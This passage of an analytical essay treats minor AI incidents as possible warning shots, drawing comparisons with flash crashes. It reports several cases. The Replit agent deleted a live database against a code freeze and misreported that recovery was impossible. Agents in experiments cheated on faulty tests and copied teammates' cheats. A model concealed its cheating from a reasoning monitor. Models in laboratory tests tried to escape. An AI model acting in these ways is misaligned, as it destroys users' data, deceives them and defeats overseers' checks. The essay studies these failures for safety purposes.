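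Bradford Tousley, an official at the US military research agency DARPA, agreed that war has no "time out" but was less worried about speed. He told Scharre that even a hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, which gives people some time to react. He made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where a bad event can happen in milliseconds.

The mutual fund's selling program followed its operators' instructions, although Scharre calls it a malfunctioning algorithm. A test of that program alone might therefore have found nothing wrong.

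The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a danger similar to flash crashes, though it does not mention them. Each firm can manage its own risks well while the firms together make the market unstable. If many of them use similar AI models, they may take similar positions and all sell at once. A model could also learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

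Like the crowding theory of mini flash crashes, this is mostly a plausible argument about what could happen. In a 2024 survey, firms described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England told members of parliament in April 2026 that it was testing AI risks with simulations. These would focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing at once. The Bank also wants to learn about "near misses" involving AI.

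### Will people recognise a warning shot?

A warning shot is a limited failure that people recognise as a sign of a larger danger and act on. Some writers expect AI to produce warning shots because imperfect systems will fail early. *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, named after a video-game player known for charging into a fight too soon, notes that language models often misjudge their own abilities. A faulty system with harmful aims might therefore act before it could succeed.

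*Preparing for a warning shot* is also more hopeful than early writing on AI safety, which often assumed that AI would seem fine until it caused a catastrophe, with no public failure first. The paper considers that assumption weaker now, partly because models can be very good at some tasks and poor at others. But it finds that almost nobody is planning how to respond to a warning shot.

Early failures are not enough to prevent larger ones if nobody understands them. Regulators did not know about the thousands of mini flash crashes before 2010. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) criticises AI safety advocates who expect small disasters to win people over without further effort.

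Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people have already dismissed clear signs of danger. In laboratory tests, AI models have cheated on coding problems and tried to escape from the computers they ran on, but people could discount each case because it was rare or the test was contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares expect later, more competent attempts to seem like old news, much as circuit-breaker halts stopped attracting attention after the first few.

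*Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers several possible events, including pandemics caused with AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. That conclusion depends on what counts as adequate. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* calls a warning shot convincing only if it makes more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. The May 2010 crash would have failed a similar test, because regulators introduced trading pauses and price bands but did not try to end automated trading.

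Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the most dangerous failures will not resemble earlier ones. They think a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any visible disaster would come from a weaker system. People might learn the wrong lesson from such a disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that they needed to build better AI for defence.

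If this argument is right, a record of minor incidents can't show how likely a superintelligent system is to seize control, just as a record of small price falls can miss a mechanism that operates only in large ones. But the argument is hard to test, because it predicts that such systems would give no visible warning. Minor incidents could still be good evidence about serious accidents with weaker systems.

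Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI companies cannot learn from failures as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire in 1967. Engineers traced that fire to its probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. AI companies usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. This makes it very hard to remove the trigger of an incident, but a company can sometimes remove the amplifier without understanding the model.

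### The Replit database deletion

Replit makes an AI agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs.

Smaller failures preceded the deletion. Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and made-up data during his first eight days with the agent, but still seemed positive about it. On the ninth day he discovered the deletion, which had happened during a code freeze, when he had told the agent to change nothing.

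The agent then wrongly reported that it could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025), and wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, had worked after all.

The public databases recorded the outcome less accurately. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit mentions the false report about the rollback, but still lists significant data loss as a result. Anyone who relied on the OECD entry would not learn that one defence still worked, which is the most useful fact about the incident.

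The four tests for a precursor give mixed results. The deletion easily passes the recognition test because Lemkin posted about it on 18 July, and two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and announced changes.

The incident also shares a mechanism with possible larger accidents, at least those of the same kind. The agent could change live data, and Lemkin's written instructions did not stop it. Any organisation that gives an agent this much access has the same weakness, and a hospital or bank could lose far more than Lemkin did. The incident is much weaker evidence about an AI system that deliberately tries to seize control, which would need other abilities and have to get past other defences.

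Whether an incident came first depends on which failure we compare it with. The unauthorised changes came before the deletion, so they could have been precursors to it. But in July 2025 nobody could know whether a larger failure would follow the deletion, so the order of events could not help people decide how to respond.

The prediction test needs data on ordinary projects. Suppose an agent makes unauthorised changes in every project that later loses its database and in 20% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.2, or 5. If one project in 10,000 loses its database, the risk after an unauthorised change is still only about one in 2,000. That would be a good reason to check the backups, even though a deletion would remain unlikely. Replit might be able to calculate the real figures from its logs, but outsiders cannot.

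### What stood between Replit and permanent loss

The agent triggered the incident by running destructive commands, and the public accounts do not establish why it ran them. Tom's Hardware says the agent "panicked". A language model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, especially when the same agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored.

The main factor that made the incident worse was easier to identify. An agent working on software in development could also change the live database, so a mistake that should have affected only test data reached real records.

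Nuclear analysts would count the code freeze as a failed defence and ask how likely the remaining defences were to fail too. The main one was the rollback, and The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described one that reversed database changes. But it could help only if Lemkin tried it, and the agent had told him it would not work.

To see how much the false report could matter, suppose the rollback fails 2% of the time, and 30% of users believe the agent and never try the rollback.

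chance of permanent loss = 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.02) = 0.314

If every user tried the rollback, the chance of permanent loss would be 0.02, so the false report makes it about 16 times as likely. The deletion and the false report are related faults, because the same agent got past one defence and then discouraged Lemkin from using the next.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. Separating the databases is the most robust of these changes because it limits the damage regardless of why an agent runs a destructive command, much as price bands limit a stock's fall regardless of the cause.

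### Do agents that behave well alone behave well in groups?

The Replit case involved one agent, but companies increasingly use teams of agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads in such teams, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests. One test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test. An agent that could not finish was supposed to stop and explain why. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke the rule to pass the faulty test.

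In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. The results below come from different experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Shared record containing only honest work | 4% |
| Shared record containing a cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| Shared record containing a cheat after an AI review, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

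A clean record in the first two situations would have given little idea of what happened in the third. Agents also sometimes cheated without an example to follow. In the first round of one team experiment, 33% cheated while the shared record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated.

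Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, let each agent see the work of six neighbours, and set up one agent in each network to cheat. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the 44% rate does not apply to every problem.

The experiments in which Vaid changed only the shared record are better evidence than the networks that seeing a cheat causes cheating. Agents near a cheater in a network could also have differed in other ways, such as working on a problem that was easier to cheat on.

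The results also depend on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. So we can't assume that one company's models always resist copying.

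### Why teams checked less

A group can become less safe in ways other than cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

In one task, they had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted in the final test, where 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

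With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same model's team scored only 3 points lower on safety. A good result on the recommender task would have been a poor guide to performance on the sepsis task.

The researchers used another model to read the transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, less likely to discover that it could harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the harm once they discovered it. Across five models, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. They explained the news recommender results less well.

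Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety and have the project manager write a document stating what safety required. The study covered only Claude models and used the single agent's tradeoff between safety and cost as the standard. Teams that caught fewer sepsis cases also tended to spend less, so their lower scores partly reflect a different tradeoff between safety and cost.

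High-frequency traders show a similar contrast, since they tended to trade against extreme moves in one stock but with extreme moves across several stocks. The causes differ, though. The traders worked for competing firms and probably pulled back because their risk of losing money had grown. Vaid's agents copied their teammates' work, and the agents in the hospital task kept to their own part of a shared project. The remedy may differ too. Giving one agent responsibility for safety often helped, and that agent had no competing interest. French market makers had agreed to keep quoting prices, which could cost them money, and they still sold in wider falls.

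### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Minor AI incidents are in some ways more worrying than mini flash crashes, because their harm can be harder to reverse. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades, which involved 5.5 million shares according to IT Brew (2025). A company can restore a deleted database if it has a backup, but nobody can reverse a death or make a stolen file secret again.

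Traders can also check a stock price against the company's business. They could tell that one cent was an absurd price for an Accenture share because the business had not changed. An AI agent's work may have no such outside check. In Vaid's experiments, the test that decided whether to accept the code was wrong, so it counted cheating as success.

AI models also change between incidents. On the hospital task, the gap between single agents and teams was about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 59 for Mythos Preview. A record of incidents with one model could therefore be misleading about its successor. Markets change too, as they did when new trading rules took effect in 2007, but a company can replace the model behind a product overnight.

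A capable AI system might also hide its failures. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers used the monitor's verdicts in training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning. Fewer detected incidents could therefore mean that a model has become better at avoiding detection. Mini flash crashes, by contrast, were easy to overlook, but the exchanges still recorded every trade.

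AI incidents are easier to study in one respect, because a developer can rerun them if it has kept the model version, instructions and data involved, whereas nobody can rerun the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with a fuller order book. Srinivasan and colleagues ran most versions of their software tasks about 30 times, and Vaid changed one label in the shared record and measured the effect. Doing the same after a real incident would show the developer how often the failure happens.

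Agents also leave logs in ordinary language, which are easier to interpret than a list of trades. Srinivasan and colleagues could see from such logs whether an agent had noticed a problem and left it to someone else. But written reasoning can omit the real cause of a model's behaviour, so rerunning the case under changed conditions gives better evidence than the model's explanation.

### Questions to ask about a minor incident

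- How many more defences would have had to fail before the harm became serious? In the Replit case, it could have been just one. The nuclear regulator's method can turn the answer into a probability.
- Where else do people rely on the safeguard that failed? The warning that a Citigroup trader dismissed in 2020 mattered because traders could dismiss others in the same way, as one did in 2022.
- How often does the same behaviour cause no harm? The high liquid levels at Texas City show why this count matters. For an AI agent, logs and reruns can supply it.
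- Could other agents copy the failure? In Vaid's experiments, adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Timing mattered too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted.
- Was anyone responsible for checking the whole system? Srinivasan and colleagues found that several agents could each complete their own part without anyone testing the result. A team therefore needs its own safety test, on the task it will actually perform.
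- What evidence is there besides the AI system's own account? Lemkin learned that his data could be restored only by trying the rollback that the agent had ruled out.
- Would the repair work if a different mistake came next? Knight Capital's narrow repairs in 2011 did not. Replit's separation of databases should protect live data from many kinds of mistake, provided that the agent cannot get around it.
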